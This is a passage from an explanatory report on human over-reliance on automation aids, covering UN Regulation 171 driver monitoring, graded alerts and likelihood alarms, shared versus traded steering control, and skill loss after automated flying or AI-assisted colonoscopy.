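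According to Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems could do. Economist Enterprise, part of the group that publishes *The Economist*, carried out the survey, and the brake maker Brembo paid for it. The survey recorded specialists' opinions and did not measure how many crashes misuse causes. The 30% figure is also well short of a consensus.

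### Regulation 171

The United States has no federal standard for Level 2 systems. Many other countries, including those of the European Union, use the vehicle regulations of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. Its introduction warns, in a version of Bainbridge's last irony, that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they will supervise it.

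The regulation distinguishes three ways in which a manoeuvre such as a lane change can begin:

- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands it without any prompt from the car.
- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes it with at least a visual signal, and does nothing unless the driver agrees.
- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives notice, where possible at least 3 seconds ahead, and then goes ahead unless the driver intervenes.

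A driver-confirmed lane change is much like a mode suggestion on a robot arm, but the regulation adds some protection the 2023 arm lacked. The car may propose a manoeuvre only for a good reason, and even after the driver agrees, it must check that the reason still exists and that the way is clear. These checks catch only the bad suggestions that the car's sensors can reveal, and a driver who confirms by habit provides no further check.

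The second and third kinds differ mainly in what happens when the driver does nothing. If the driver is daydreaming, a car that needs confirmation stays in its lane, while a car that only gives notice changes lanes. At 130 km/h, a driver with 3 seconds' notice has about 108 metres in which to look, judge and object. The regulation forbids any manoeuvre if the monitor detects that the driver is disengaged, so the safety of system-initiated manoeuvres depends heavily on how well the monitor works.

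Carmakers can obtain approval under different versions of the regulation, so what a driver encounters in December 2026 depends on the car. The original text, in force since 22 September 2024, has full rules for manoeuvres that the driver requests or confirms, but leaves blank most of the specific rules for those that the car starts itself. A first series of amendments, from 2025, adds rules for manoeuvres that the car starts. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a register of the negotiating documents, shows that in May 2026 a UN working party was reviewing a further change to that series, which would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. Other GlobalAutoRegs entries show that the working party was also discussing changes to a second series of amendments and clarifications to the original text, including how to detect a disengaged driver.

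The original version requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes and hands. Above 10 km/h, it must give its warnings within the times below, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go. The longer time for hands applies if the car can confirm throughout the extra delay that the driver is looking at the road.

| Stage | Eyes away from the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s or 10 s |
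| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s or 20 s |
| Instruction to take over without assistance | 13 s | No separate limit |
| Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s or 30 s |

A manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages. If the car begins such a stop more than once, the system must become unavailable until the driver next starts the car. At 130 km/h, these limits still let a driver look away for 180 metres before the first request and for 650 metres before the car begins to stop.

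The San Antonio driver would not have reached the first of these limits in his last 5 seconds, because none of his glances at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds. Like Ford, the regulation sets 0.2 seconds as the shortest look at the road that can count as renewed attention. But the look must also be long enough for the situation, and makers must deal with repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road or warning the driver immediately. A system that behaved like the Ford's should fail this requirement. However, the regulation gives no figure for it, so an approval authority has to judge each maker's solution, whereas Euro NCAP's test uses a fixed number.

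The regulation states that monitors detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess what the driver is thinking. The drivers on Victor's test track who hit an obstacle while looking at it would therefore have passed the eye and hand checks. Other parts of the regulation address this problem indirectly, by requiring manufacturers to explain the system's limits and forbidding them to mislead customers about its capabilities. Explicit instructions did not prevent the test-track crashes, so there is little reason to expect a manual to help much.

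Makers must also help drivers keep track of which mode the car is in. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which retells a *New York Times* article of September 2026, describes the case of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years. He said that he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing the system was on. His car drifted into oncoming traffic. The article contains a general warning about complacency but cites no study, so this is only an anecdote, though it shows that a driver can rely on an aid that is not running. Better hazard detection in that aid would not have helped Shanahan.

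Regulation 171 is also stricter about speed than Ford was. Ford let drivers set its speed-limit function to run up to 20 mph over the limit, or use BlueCruise without that function. The regulation does not allow a default setting above the limit the car has detected. In July 2026, Reuters reported that a Swedish transport authority had recommended voting against a Europe-wide rollout of Tesla's supervised self-driving software unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits.

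### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers quickly learn what a reminder requires. In a field study published in 2025, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, recorded people using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. The system detected hands by the small turning force they applied. According to the NTSB, drivers received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average. Such a sensor can fail to detect a still hand, so some of these drivers may have been holding the wheel. Even so, a warning every few minutes suggests that drivers did not treat the requirement as constant.

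The study had only 14 drivers. After the first week, they responded better to warnings, which escalated to the more urgent stages much less often. But the drivers also spent more time on other activities. If the researchers had recorded only the escalated warnings, they would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more careful.

The San Antonio driver fits this pattern. Earlier in the same trip, his car twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel and detected them within 2 seconds each time, but a few minutes later he was not watching the road. In a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

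Reminders may still help, since the same drivers might have looked away for longer without them. On Victor's test track, reminders did keep people's eyes on the road. Most of the field studies lack a comparison group that drove the same car without reminders, so they cannot show how much the reminders helped. They do show that a driver can satisfy a sensor without doing the job the sensor was meant to check. A monitor that requires a 2-second look at the road is harder to satisfy without paying attention than one that accepts 0.2 seconds, and the longer look gives the driver more chance to see something.

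Better automation can make the reminders less effective. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues, who found that drivers did considerably more side tasks with a newer system that could steer for longer without a break than with an older one from the same maker. In a 2024 survey of owners by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one maker to 52% for another. Owners who were more comfortable doing this also reported more side tasks. The survey cannot show which came first, and people who want to use their phones may choose the cars that make it easiest.

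The NTSB therefore wants carmakers to monitor drivers and also to design the automation so that it keeps them involved, for instance by letting driver and car share the steering. Shared steering requires the driver to hold the wheel, so it could not have helped in the hands-free mode that both Fords were using.

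## Alerts graded by likelihood or urgency

The San Antonio driver's two warnings meant only that he had looked away for five seconds, and they would have sounded the same on an empty road. The stages that Regulation 171 prescribes also rise with the time a driver looks away, regardless of traffic. The graded alert that one robot-arm participant asked for would instead help people decide how much attention to give each problem.

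### Likelihood, urgency and size

Designers can grade an alert by how likely the problem is, how soon someone must act, or how large a change the aid proposes. An alert can rate high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup, and its program calculates that the gripper almost certainly needs to turn five degrees within a second to keep the cup from tipping. The proposed change is urgent and probably right, but small. Later, when the arm is standing still over an empty table, the program proposes a half-turn on very little evidence. That change is large, but it is not urgent and is probably wrong.

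In the 2023 robot-arm experiment, the prompt depended only on how far off course the arm was. Adding levels based on the same measure would have shown users the size of the error, but not how likely the suggestion was to be right. Some users might have taken a stronger prompt as stronger evidence for the suggestion.

### How often an alert is right

The chance that an alert is correct depends on how common the problem is, as well as on how good the aid is. Let *p* be the base rate, which is now the share of steps at which there really is a problem. The hit rate *h* is the share of problems that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless steps that set one off. A fraction *hp* of all steps then brings a correct alert and a fraction *f*(1 − *p*) brings a false one. The chance that an alert is correct is therefore

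*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If problems occur at 2% of steps, an aid with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is correct in only about 28% of its alerts, because harmless steps are 49 times as common as problems.

Now suppose the aid also measures how strong the evidence is, and sorts the same alerts into two levels. The high level covers 70% of the problems and 0.5% of the harmless steps. The low level covers another 25% of the problems and 4.5% of the harmless steps. Over 10,000 steps, the totals look like this:

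| Signal | Times it occurs | Real problems | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alert | 680 | 190 | 28% |
| High level | 189 | 140 | 74% |
| Low level | 491 | 50 | 10% |
| No alert | 9,320 | 10 | 0.1% |

The split gives operators information that a single alert leaves out, but it does not make the aid more accurate. The aid still catches the same 190 problems and misses the same ten.

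How useful that information is depends on the consequences of a mistake. Assume that a check takes one second and always prevents the loss. If a missed problem loses the user five seconds, a user whose alerts have two levels should check the high alerts and skip the low ones, which saves about four minutes compared with checking every alert. If a missed problem means a spill that takes 200 seconds to clean up, the user should check both levels, because skipping the low alerts would save 491 seconds of checking but lose 10,000 seconds to spills. The levels can still help the user decide which alert to deal with first.

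Alerts are wrong much more often when the problem they detect is rare. Raja Parasuraman and Peter Hancock calculated this effect for collision warnings in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), edited by Scerbo and Mouloua. If one event in 1,000 was an impending collision, a system that caught 99.2% of them and had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would be right in only about one in six of its warnings. They also used an estimate from traffic on Interstate 40 in Albuquerque, where a simulation without warnings produced 173 crashes per million stops by the vehicle in front. At that rate, more than a third of warnings would be false even with a hit rate of 99.99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

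### What people learn from a single signal

When an alarm always sounds the same, people can learn only how often it is right overall. In a 2014 experiment by Dietrich Manzey and two colleagues, 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half the alarms were correct, but 90% did so when nine out of ten were. Others responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be correct. When fewer than about 40% were correct, more people ignored nearly all of them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

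People can therefore learn either to accept a single loud signal automatically or to disregard it, depending on how reliable it has been. Users of the 2023 robot arm had good reason to accept its prompts at once, but the tone and vibration were the same for obvious and doubtful changes. An arm with a real camera would produce more doubtful suggestions, and uniform prompts would not show users which ones to check more closely.

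A correct signal can also annoy people. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms, which irritate people because they do not fit the context. A correct mode suggestion is a nuisance if the user already knew what to do. A sound also interrupts the user's concentration, which is useful if a cup is about to fall but annoying if the arm is only slightly off the best path.

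### False alarms and misses

People use an alert system in two ways. They respond when it sounds, and they relax or do something else when it is silent. Researchers often call the first behaviour compliance and only the second reliance, although both are reliance in the broader sense.

False alarms mainly make people less willing to respond to alerts, and misses make them less willing to relax when there is no alert, as in Yamani's experiment. A lower alert threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. People then tend to respond less readily to alerts but depend more on the silence between them, as Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). A higher threshold has the opposite effects.

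Missed events and false alarms can both harm a person's other work. Someone who doesn't trust an alarm to sound when it should has to keep checking the gauges. False alarms interrupt. Colcombe's dissertation reports four experiments with a cockpit traffic display in which aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate memory in the tasks people were doing at the same time.

Over-reliance is often more dangerous when an aid gives no alert than when it gives one. If an aid rarely misses a problem, people have good reason to stop looking while it is silent, so they are poorly prepared when it does miss one. In the engine-monitoring experiments, people missed failures because a green light stayed on, and grading the red light more finely would not have helped them.

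### Experiments with likelihood alarms

In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues proposed alarms graded by likelihood. Their participants worked on another task while a four-level alarm indicated the probability of a problem with colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarm improved responses to alerts only when the workload was high. The study had only four participants, and later writers disagree about whether the alarm helped them divide their attention between the tasks.

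Rebecca Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test in Berlin, published in 2014, with 60 people and a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals and, every eight seconds, decided whether to repair a container the system had checked. One version gave a red alarm whenever it detected a possible fault. The graded version used the same threshold but divided its alerts into amber warnings and red alarms. For 100 containers, it gave 52 warnings and 16 alarms, and 14 of the alarms were correct. Half the participants with each version could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

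| What participants did | Single alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm in the graded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, when they had no picture to check | 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Opened the picture first, when they had one | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without opening the picture | 1% | 1% | 63% |

Without the picture, people with the graded version made fewer wrong decisions than people with the single alarm. When the picture was available, people made equally few with either version. Participants also completed more orders with the graded version, whether or not they had the picture, presumably because they spent less time on alerts. They trusted the graded version more than the single alarm.

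This is good evidence that people can use two levels of alert sensibly. But part of the saving came from accepting most red alarms without checking them, although two of the 16 were false. Participants lost two points for a needless repair, the same as for a missed fault, whereas a wrong movement by a robot arm could scald someone. Faults were also common, at around 30% of containers, and the picture showed at once whether there was a fault. A robot arm's user would have to work harder to check a suggestion.

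Other experiments have found no benefit from graded alerts. In Colcombe's dissertation, three-level alerts did not offset the harm that a low alert threshold did to people's other tasks. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the related experiment by Wickens and Colcombe tested likelihood alarms, because its levels indicated the distance between aircraft, which is closer to urgency.

A later experiment by Anna Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey raises a more serious doubt about graded alerts. They used much the same plant, without the picture, and compared four alarm systems with about 15 people each. A single alarm with a low threshold was correct 43% of the time, and people ignored many of its alerts. Splitting those alerts into two levels did not significantly improve decisions, but splitting them into three did. A single alarm with a stricter threshold, which was correct 69% of the time, produced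 the best results. Its users responded to every alert, so they missed the fewest faults even though the alarm detected fewer of them.

The participants with three alert levels also simplified them. Ten of 14 ignored most of the weakest warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the middle ones, as they did to the strongest. Many in effect treated the system as a single alarm with a strict threshold.

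The scoring favoured that approach because a needless repair and a missed fault again carried the same penalty, so it made sense to ignore any alert that was probably wrong. The weakest warnings were right only 18% of the time. If the penalty for a missed fault had been ten times that for a needless repair, people should have responded even to those warnings, and the strict alarm's built-in misses would have been penalised much more heavily. All the users of the strict alarm also made the same numbers of errors, because they did what it indicated. This was sensible, since they had no other information, but a person who copies the alarm cannot catch its mistakes.

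In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) found that graded alerts can make people perform worse when an aid is very accurate. Eighteen graduate students looked for weapons and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Each student used both a two-message version ("Danger" and "Safe") and a graded version that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". With the 90% aid, the students separated dangerous bags from harmless ones significantly better with two messages than with four. With four, they did worse on average than the aid would have done alone.

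Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and stress. The messages may also have encouraged people to overrule an aid that was better at the task than they were. The experiment did not show which messages led to the errors, and only six students used the 90% aid, so the reversal needs to be tested with more people. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate aids, although the two versions did not differ significantly at the lower reliabilities.

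### Collision warnings that build up

A car closing in on the vehicle ahead can give a mild warning early and a stronger one later. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004), in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*, compared graded and single-stage warnings in a driving simulator. Forty drivers followed another car while handling email by voice. The car ahead braked 21 times over three drives, at three levels of severity. The graded system warned drivers each time, with a sound or seat vibration that grew stronger with the severity of the braking. The single-stage system gave only three warnings, all for severe braking. In most events, the car ahead soon sped up again and the driver did not need to brake.

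At the end of the last drive, the car ahead braked hard. Seven of the 20 drivers with the single-stage warning hit it, compared with three of the 20 with the graded warning, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). When the braking was severe, drivers with the graded warning did do better on a more sensitive measure, based on how close each driver came to a collision.

Drivers with the graded warning also braked unnecessarily in fewer events, 7 of 276 compared with 14 of 280. They more often just took their foot off the accelerator, which has little downside and gains time if the car ahead then brakes harder. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the single-stage system gave no warning in most of these events. Drivers with the graded system had also received seven times as many warnings by the end, which gave them more practice. The extra warnings did not seem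 to dull their responses, but the drives lasted less than an hour in total.

In a second experiment, 20 drivers tried four systems and ranked them. Lee and colleagues conclude that drivers trusted graded warnings more, but their figures suggest that the type of signal mattered more than the grading. The average trust rank, where 4 was highest, was 3.06 for graded vibration and 2.75 for single-stage vibration, compared with 2.13 for graded sound and 2.06 for single-stage sound. For annoyance, where a higher rank was worse, the averages were 3.31 for single-stage sound, 2.88 for graded sound and about 2 for each type of vibration. The robot-arm prompt in 2023 combined a vibration with a tone. For the people who found that prompt annoying, removing the tone might help more than adding levels.

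Earlier warnings give people more time but are more likely to be false. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that a threat may disappear after an early alert, and that false alerts can damage a system's credibility. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed 46 young drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to indicate which side a hazard was on. When beeps came half a second before the hazard began, drivers responded an average of 77 milliseconds after it began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard started together. The early beeps lowered accuracy by about 3% compared with having no beeps.

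Every video in that experiment contained a hazard, so the beeps could be badly timed but never false. Song and Wolfe note that earlier studies repeatedly found that false alarms make people respond less to warnings. In some simulator studies, however, drivers braked sooner with warnings that had a false-alarm rate above 20% than with no warnings. The risk that drivers will stop responding is a reason to keep an early warning mild and save the strong signal for a danger that is still there a moment later. The early warning doesn't help drivers who ignore the mild signal too.

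### Showing pilots an aid's confidence

An aid can also display its confidence continuously instead of sounding an alert. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

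The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. The reversals matter most for recovery. A pilot who knows that the advice was uncertain has a reason to try the opposite response when the first one fails, unlike the pilots who followed wrong advice in Sarter and Schroeder's icing study. The display may instead have helped by leading pilots to pay closer attention to the ice, and the experiment with the updates did not separate the two explanations.

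Such a display helps only if high confidence goes with correct advice and people know how to use the figure. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) deals with computer-security analysts who decide which alerts to pursue. In its simulation, poorly aligned confidence signals led to worse results than the baseline display. More information about an aid is not always better, particularly if the aid is poor. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (2024) found that people raised more false alarms with a more transparent aid when the aid was right 33% or 66% of the time, but not when it was right 83% of the time.

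### Grading a mode suggestion

None of these experiments used graded mode suggestions, so any design for a robot arm is an extrapolation. A strong alarm is meant to make people act quickly, and it makes sense to reserve it for cases where the evidence is good. But if a robot arm graded its suggestions this way, the most prominent ones would nearly always be right, and users would soon accept them without looking. The weak suggestions, which most need a human decision, would be the easiest to overlook.

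It might be better to use signal strength for urgency and show likelihood in another way. A strong vibration could then mean only that something is about to tip or collide. A confident suggestion could appear as a plain arrow, without a sound. When the evidence is poor, the arm could stop and show two movements side by side, with neither selected, so the user has to choose. This would also regularly remind users that other movements exist, which some people forgot in the 2023 experiment. Stopping takes time, so the arm should not do it often.

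The program would need a reliable confidence estimate, which could come from records of users' corrections. LAMS, the system in which a language model switched modes, was right far more often about tilting the gripper up or down than about turning it left or right. An arm with that record could switch modes by itself to tilt the gripper and ask the user before switching to turn it. But such a record, like the scoring of LAMS, would count wrong suggestions as correct if users accepted them, so the estimate would be too high where people rely on the aid too much.

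An arm could also respond to how the user behaves. In a 2020 study, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested cues that draw attention to badly calibrated trust, and found that each cue they tried improved calibration compared with no cue. Their work supports showing such a cue only when someone's trust seems to need correcting. A user who had accepted 50 suggestions in a row, each within a fraction of a second, might be a candidate for a cue, although with a very good aid that user may be doing nothing wrong.

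Designers can also vary how much detail spoken alerts include. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) found that 114 people monitoring simulated drones detected more problems when the alerts left out details that listeners could supply themselves.

Graded suggestions would still fail when the program assigns a high probability to a wrong suggestion. If it misidentifies a bowl in the camera image as a cup, it may calculate a high probability for a grasp that cannot work and show the user its most reassuring signal. In the 10,000-step example, 49 of the 189 high-level alerts were false. These are the false alerts that people are most likely to accept, just as most participants in the chemical plant repaired containers on a red alarm without opening the picture.

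Graded alerts also do not help when the aid has detected nothing. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver had registered the loss of the satellites, so a signal that grew stronger with every hour of dead reckoning might well have prevented the grounding. But the autopilot's position-fix alarm compared two estimates that contained the same error, so it would have stayed silent even with ten levels.

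## Keeping manual control in use

When an aid is wrong and gives no alert, the user needs a way to operate the machine without it. A manual fallback can exist for years and still be of little use. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a second receiver, a second radar and a wheel they could turn by hand, but for more than a day they relied on none of them. The owner of an assistive arm might not have pressed the button that switches off its suggestions since the day the arm was installed. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) notes that people returning to manual control can be slower or less accurate than if they had never used an aid. Designers can try to prevent this by handing the task back from time to time, or by building the aid so that the user always does part of the work.

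### Ten minutes with the gauges

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether briefly returning an automated task to people helps them monitor it afterward. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many of the computer's failures did so. For the comparison groups, the computer handled the gauges throughout. All groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both groups that could get the task back caught significantly more than the comparison groups.

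*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), an edited collection of papers for the US Navy, includes what appears to be an earlier account of this experiment, with 18 participants. On average, participants caught about 35% of the computer's failures before the manual period and about 62% after it. In the first ten minutes after the computer took over again, the groups that had worked by hand caught about 60% of its failures and the comparison group about 30%. The gap narrowed over the remaining half-hour. The researchers thought the benefit was wearing off, but the 62% average suggests that the comparison group may also have been improving, as one of Bagheri and Jamieson's groups later did without any manual period.

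Experienced pilots also did better after ten minutes of manual control. In a further experiment, participants took back manual control of the gauges once in the second session and once in the third, and their detection was better from then on. The researchers suggested that repeated handovers might eliminate the problem indefinitely, but two handovers in one experiment are weak evidence for that.

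It is also unclear why the manual period helped. Extra practice before the computer took over had made little difference, so lack of skill probably wasn't the whole problem. Having participants catch every malfunction themselves for ten minutes may have broken a habit of watching a pointer drift and waiting for the computer to fix it. Or they may have concluded that the experimenters cared about the gauges after all. The comparison groups had no interruption, so the results fit either explanation. If a reminder would work as well, it would be much easier to provide.

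When people take the task back and watch the gauges by hand, they miss malfunctions that the computer would have caught. Suppose 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes, as in the 1993 experiment, and a person alone catches 75% of them. One person works by hand for ten minutes, then leaves the gauges to the computer for 40 minutes and catches 62% of the malfunctions it misses. Another leaves the gauges to the computer for all 50 minutes and catches 35% of the malfunctions it misses. The table shows how many of the 80 malfunctions each person and the computer would handle together.

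| | No manual period | Ten minutes by hand, then 40 with the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer catches 14 of every 16 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Computer catches 9 of every 16 | 57.3 | 65.4 |

The manual period clearly reduces misses overall with the worse computer. With the better one, the extra misses during the ten minutes cancel out the later gains, and with an aid that was right 99% of the time, there would be more misses overall. The computer could keep monitoring in the background during the manual period and step in when the person missed something, which would prevent most of the extra misses. But if people knew about this backup, the manual period might help them less.

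Switching too often between manual and automated control may also do harm. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people could let a computer steer for two minutes at a time, and did so between 3 and 10 times in each 20-minute session. In a preliminary analysis, performance got worse as the number of switches rose, although people who were struggling may have switched more. Performance suffered less when participants chose when to switch than when the computer imposed a schedule copied from someone else's choices. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people worked manually, then with automation, then manually again, for ten minutes each.

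### Sharing the wheel

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished traded control from shared control. In traded control, the person and the computer do a task at different times, as with the gauges, while in shared control they do it at the same time. In a car, for example, a motor can gently turn the steering wheel towards the course the computer has calculated, and the driver feels the push and can go along with it or push back. A control stick or an accelerator pedal can work in the same way. Under the definition in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a mode suggestion is not shared control, because the aid only proposes something and leaves the person to decide and act.

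Petermeijer had led an experiment with the same two colleagues, published in 2015, to find out what drivers do when this guidance suddenly stops. Thirty-two people drove a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h along an empty road with a single lane 3.6 metres wide. The computer predicted where the car would be in one second if the driver held the wheel still. It then applied a turning force of

*T* = *K*(*De* + *Pφ*),

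where *e* is the predicted distance from the middle of the lane and *φ* is the predicted error in the car's heading. *D* and *P* set how much each error counts, and *K* sets the overall strength. A stronger version doubled *K*. Two other versions left the driver alone unless *e* reached half a metre. One of these stopped pushing as soon as the prediction was back within that limit, while the other kept going until the car was nearly in the middle.

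Everyone drove once with each version of the guidance and once without it, for just over seven minutes each time. Near the end, the guidance switched off without warning 41 metres before a bend. The researchers compared this bend with an identical one near the start, where the guidance still worked. The table gives each driver's greatest distance from the middle of the lane, averaged across drivers, in metres.

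| | Bend with guidance working | Bend after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance at any time | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Only beyond half a metre | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Beyond half a metre, then back to the middle | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Continuous | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Strong continuous | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Drivers with the strongest guidance steered best while it worked and worst after it failed. On this measure, only their steering after the failure was significantly worse than driving without guidance. Drivers with the versions that intervened beyond half a metre had been steering by themselves nearly all the time, and most did not notice that the guidance had switched off.

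Drivers recovered quickly from the loss of continuous guidance, and the researchers argued that losing it was less dangerous than driving without it. They noted that drivers who lost the strong guidance stayed at least 3.7 seconds from crossing the lane edge on average, whereas unguided drivers had come within about 2.4 seconds of it at some point earlier in the drive. But that earlier part was more than 10 kilometres long, so the unguided drivers had many more chances to come close. In the bend itself, the unguided drivers stayed at least 5.2 seconds away. The experiment does show that the drift was brief, but nobody had driven with any version long enough to form much of a habit.

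A driver can hold the wheel without steering. The strong guidance by itself could keep the car closer to the middle than the average driver could unaided. Some participants resisted it, and others almost let go of the wheel.

### The case against sharing

In the 2022 paper by de Winter and colleagues, which sets out opposing positions, David Abbink favours shared control as long as drivers are responsible for catching the automation's mistakes. He argues that a driver who feels the wheel move can tell what the automation is about to do and correct it without switching it off. He cites a 2008 simulator study in which a sensor failed just before a bend without alerting the driver. Drivers who shared the steering stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over did not.

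Joost de Winter replies that this is about the worst moment for a sensor to fail, and that such failures are rare. He argues that sharing control keeps human error in the system and gives little in return. He uses another simulator study to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into danger in the rest. He expects 10 collisions with fully automatic steering, 55 with strong force guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The figure of 10 simply reflects the assumed 1% failure rate, because the experimenters had programmed the automatic steering to avoid every collision when it worked. The other two figures are more informative because they show how often people interfered with a correct manoeuvre. Emergencies also favour the machine because it reacts faster than a person, but that advantage matters less for an assistive arm, which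 can usually just stop.

Drivers may also offset the safety benefit of guidance by driving faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, people drove about 7 km/h faster on average with continuous guidance than without it. They did not drive significantly faster with guidance that acted only outside a set distance.

Abbink expects shared control to preserve skill as well, but de Winter cites research on learning movements that found physically guiding someone's hand does not help them learn and may hinder it. Neither has long-term evidence from drivers. Sebastiaan Petermeijer, who comments on both positions, adds that drivers could have their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. He concludes that handing over control suits simple, well-structured surroundings, while sharing it suits moderately complex ones where the automation's limits are hard to predict.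 This division is sensible, but the curves he draws to illustrate it are hypothetical.

Force guidance would be hard to transfer to many assistive arms. It needs a motorised joystick and a hand strong enough to push back, and some users steer with their eyes, chin or head. Stepping in only beyond a limit needs no such joystick. An arm could let the user steer in familiar modes and correct the course only when the gripper was about to hit something. The Threshold prompt in the 2023 experiment also appeared only after a deviation, but it then offered a combined movement that did most of the steering.

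### Which skills fade

Skill in continuous control lasts well. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people spent either one or eight hours practising how to keep a model aeroplane level and pointed at a target. Those who came back after a year or two did worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. Other studies have found that people forget step-by-step procedures more easily. A robot-arm user who has depended on suggestions might therefore still push the joystick competently but forget which mode comes next.

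Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar split among airline pilots in 2014. They had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

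Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before their years of automated flying, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. De Winter and colleagues describe the study's evidence for skill loss as only correlational. They also cite a 2016 study in which short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and some pilots may never have had much manual practice. A proper test would have to control how much people used automation over a long period, which few airlines or drivers would accept.

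In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. If Casner's results hold generally, this practice should include navigating with the map off, because pilots lose that skill sooner than the ability to handle the controls. Practice on a robot arm should likewise include choosing the modes.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

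A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did many more examinations in total after the AI was introduced, including those that used it, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences the researchers recorded, such as patients' ages. Without data from similar centres that never introduced AI, nobody can tell how much detection would have changed anyway.

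Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have been searching less carefully, because they had got used to having the screen marked for them, rather than losing skill. They were experienced, and three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The remedy depends on the cause, since a doctor who has stopped looking closely might recover within a few examinations, while one who has lost the skill would need retraining. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then having both groups work without it and tracking how long any difference lasted.

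### Ways out of a bad suggestion

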